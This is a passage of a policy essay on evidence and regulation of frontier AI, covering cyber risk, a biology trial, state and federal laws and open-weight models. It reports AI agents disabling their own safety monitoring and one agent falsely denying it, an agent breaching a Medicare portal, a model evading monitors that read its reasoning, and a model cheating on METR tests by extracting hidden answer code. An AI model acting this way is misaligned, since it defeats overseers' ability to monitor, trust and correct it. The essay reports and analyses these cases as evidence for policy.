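The attackers used known methods. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the NCSC, the weaknesses were all familiar and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This evidence might not justify a new policy under Casado's definition of marginal risk, which requires a new class of danger. It clearly counts as evidence of marginal risk under the definition that Bommasani and colleagues used in 2024, because attackers can do more than they could with earlier tools.

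### A biology trial with novices

The best-designed study of misuse found no clear effect. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with help from AI models of the time or with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reported that 5.2 percent of the AI group (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group (about five).

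The result supports people who had doubted that high scores on written biology questions meant practical danger. But it offers limited reassurance, because with so few successes in either group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

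The models were also at least six months old when the results came out, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A trial like this takes a summer of laboratory work, so researchers cannot repeat it for every release as they can a written test. A government that insisted on randomised trials before acting would always be judging models that most people had stopped using.

### Incidents involving AI agents

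Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In 2024, sceptics could fairly say that nobody had yet observed events of this kind. None of the cases approached the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

In one case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety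 monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Testing has caused incidents. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most gained access by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

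Nineteen cases from one company cannot show how common such behaviour is. There is no figure for how much the systems were used, a gap also found in the early crash reports on driverless cars. A company that looks hard for misbehaviour and publishes what it finds will also appear worse than one that does neither. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem only if it covered the relevant incidents. California's incident-reporting law, in force since January 2026, mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably excludes a breach like the Australian one.

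### What has become harder to measure

Several kinds of evidence, including good test results, have become less reliable as models have improved. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

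Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on whether it counted these attempts as successes.

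Tests also become less precise as models improve. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who soon joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. But the test had so few long tasks left that the model's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a specialist with good access could not tell then whether progress had sped up or the measurement was noisy. METR's November figure, on a different set of tasks, was up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast.

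Some of the most important evidence is secret. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed the evidence to avoid helping other AI developers.

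That is a reasonable commercial motive, and it may also be good for safety, but it leaves governments and the public relying on a summary of evidence they cannot check. Casper and colleagues had argued in 2025 that companies' selective disclosure would prevent some lessons from being learned. In this case, even an outside evaluator with unusually good access could not share what it had seen.

### The expert report and the state laws

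California's expert group, Bommasani and colleagues, delivered its final report in June 2025, about nine months after the veto. The group did not support or oppose any particular bill. Besides the internet and tobacco, it looked at fossil fuels, where oil companies' own scientists had forecast global warming quite accurately while the industry emphasised doubt in public. Because tobacco and oil companies had known more than they told the public, the group recommended public disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

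Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down or to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

The expert report clearly influenced the law, since SB 53 adopted several of its recommendations. The influence of new knowledge about AI is less clear. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models, yet SB 53 also applies only above a threshold of computing power, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The historical evidence about tobacco and oil was decades old, and no accident had prompted the bill. The biggest change was from a liability law to a disclosure law, which needed less proof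 of danger. SB 53 also attracted less opposition, and Anthropic endorsed it, so politics mattered at least as much as evidence.

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to remove that ban and bring the act closer to California's law. The main changes came from negotiation and a wish for consistent rules, not from a finding that the risk was smaller. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers can now register with the state, and from 1 January 2027 they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

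Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Legislators acted a few months after April's alarming cyber results, but the law mostly extends what other states had done. The reason for requiring audits is that a company should not be the only judge of whether it follows its own safety framework, and that was clear without new experiments.

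All three laws are evidence-seeking rules. They should give governments some of the information that advocates of delay wanted, although the audits and New York's reports have not yet begun. None specifies a result that would lead to stricter limits.

### The federal government in June 2026

The US government moved faster once it decided that advanced models threatened national security. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

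Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The government also used export controls to restrict encryption in the 1990s. Officials can impose these controls quickly because they don't need a new vote in Congress, much as California's permit office could stop Cruise without a new law.

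Test results probably did more than any incident to change the administration's position. Two models had shown unusually large advances in cyber capability in April, and the Five Eyes warning came in June. The Australian breach also happened in June, but the country's government learned of it only in September. The administration had campaigned against AI regulation, so it preferred a response it could call voluntary.

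This is one of the fastest moves from evidence to action in the history of computing policy, and one of the least open. By early November the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders so far cannot tell what result would block a release, whether officials treat all companies alike, or whether the tests measure the right thing. If the government published what would block a release, companies could prepare and independent researchers could look for mistakes, as Blaze did with the Clipper chip.

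### Britain's postponed bill

Labour won Britain's July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans. Ministers then postponed the bill more than once. Press reports in early 2025 linked the delay to a wish to stay close to the Trump administration. That summer ministers decided to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. They had still not published a frontier AI bill by early 2026.

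Lack of knowledge does not explain these postponements. Labour had decided to legislate before AISI produced its most worrying results, and ministers delayed while the evidence became stronger. When the institute announced the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with advice. Its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The advice is useful to organisations that can strengthen their defences, but it places no duty on AI developers.

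In January 2026 an incident prompted Britain to act more quickly on a narrower subject. Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, created sexualised images of real women and children. Within weeks ministers brought into force an existing offence of creating intimate images without consent, and promised to outlaw tools designed for the purpose. As with children's privacy in the United States in 1998, people could see who was being harmed and largely agreed on the remedy.

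### The speed of learning and the speed of change

Official estimates of AI's progress have gone out of date within months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* said it was unclear whether this marked the start of a faster trend.

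Legislation is even slower. Illinois's audits will begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, time horizons would double five times in that period and become 32 times as long. Nobody can be confident that the trend will hold, but even with half as many doublings, auditors would be examining very different models from the ones legislators had in mind.

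This matters less for a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident, which applies to whatever a company has built, so the legislature does not have to predict what that will be. California's law also requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. A law that listed particular dangerous capabilities, or relied on one fixed test, would go out of date much sooner.

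AI's effects outside the laboratory have also been slower to appear than the tests suggest. Companies get much less from AI on real tasks than a naive reading of METR's chart implies, and attackers in late 2026 were still exploiting old weaknesses. Governments may therefore have more time to deal with economic effects than the capability figures suggest. They have less time to deal with cyber attacks, because the warning and the rise in attacks were only months apart.

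### Which windows are closing

The time available to learn before regulating is shrinking fastest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models of 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's comparable closed models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

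GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, a comparable one would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the latest advances. The American state disclosure laws will be in force by then, but states cannot use them to recall a downloaded model and would struggle to enforce their rules against a developer in China.

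Organisations can still use the remaining months to find and repair weaknesses with the strongest closed models before attackers get equivalent tools. Some are already doing so. The head of the NCSC said in November that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand security fixes in the previous month. Open models also have benefits, including private use and safety research that requires access to the weights, and a rule that delayed their release would delay those benefits too.

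It is still technically possible to restrict closed models after release. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed that a government could take a leading system out of use, in that case for 19 days. Developers can also add safeguards or ban users.

Investment in AI is making strict limits more expensive. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. A rule that slowed the training or sale of new models would now hurt lenders and shareholders as well as AI companies, and many of them would oppose it. This is the kind of lock-in Collingridge described, but it barely affects disclosure rules, which cost very little compared with a data centre. A sharp fall in AI share prices could weaken the industry's influence and make strict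 rules easier to pass.

The evidence on dependence is thinner. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023, but many people who use a chatbot every week could stop with little trouble. Dependence is deeper where companies have rebuilt their work around AI or given agents control of accounts and software. The June withdrawal was a weak test of dependence because customers could switch to other models while Anthropic's were unavailable.

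Political support for regulating frontier AI grew in the United States after 2024, as three states passed frontier AI laws and members of both parties proposed federal audits. Federal preemption could still block state laws without replacing them with federal rules. The industry is spending heavily on elections. A political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and made a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act one of its first targets. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. In Britain, by contrast, the government had the votes to pass a frontier AI law throughout 2025 but chose not to introduce one.
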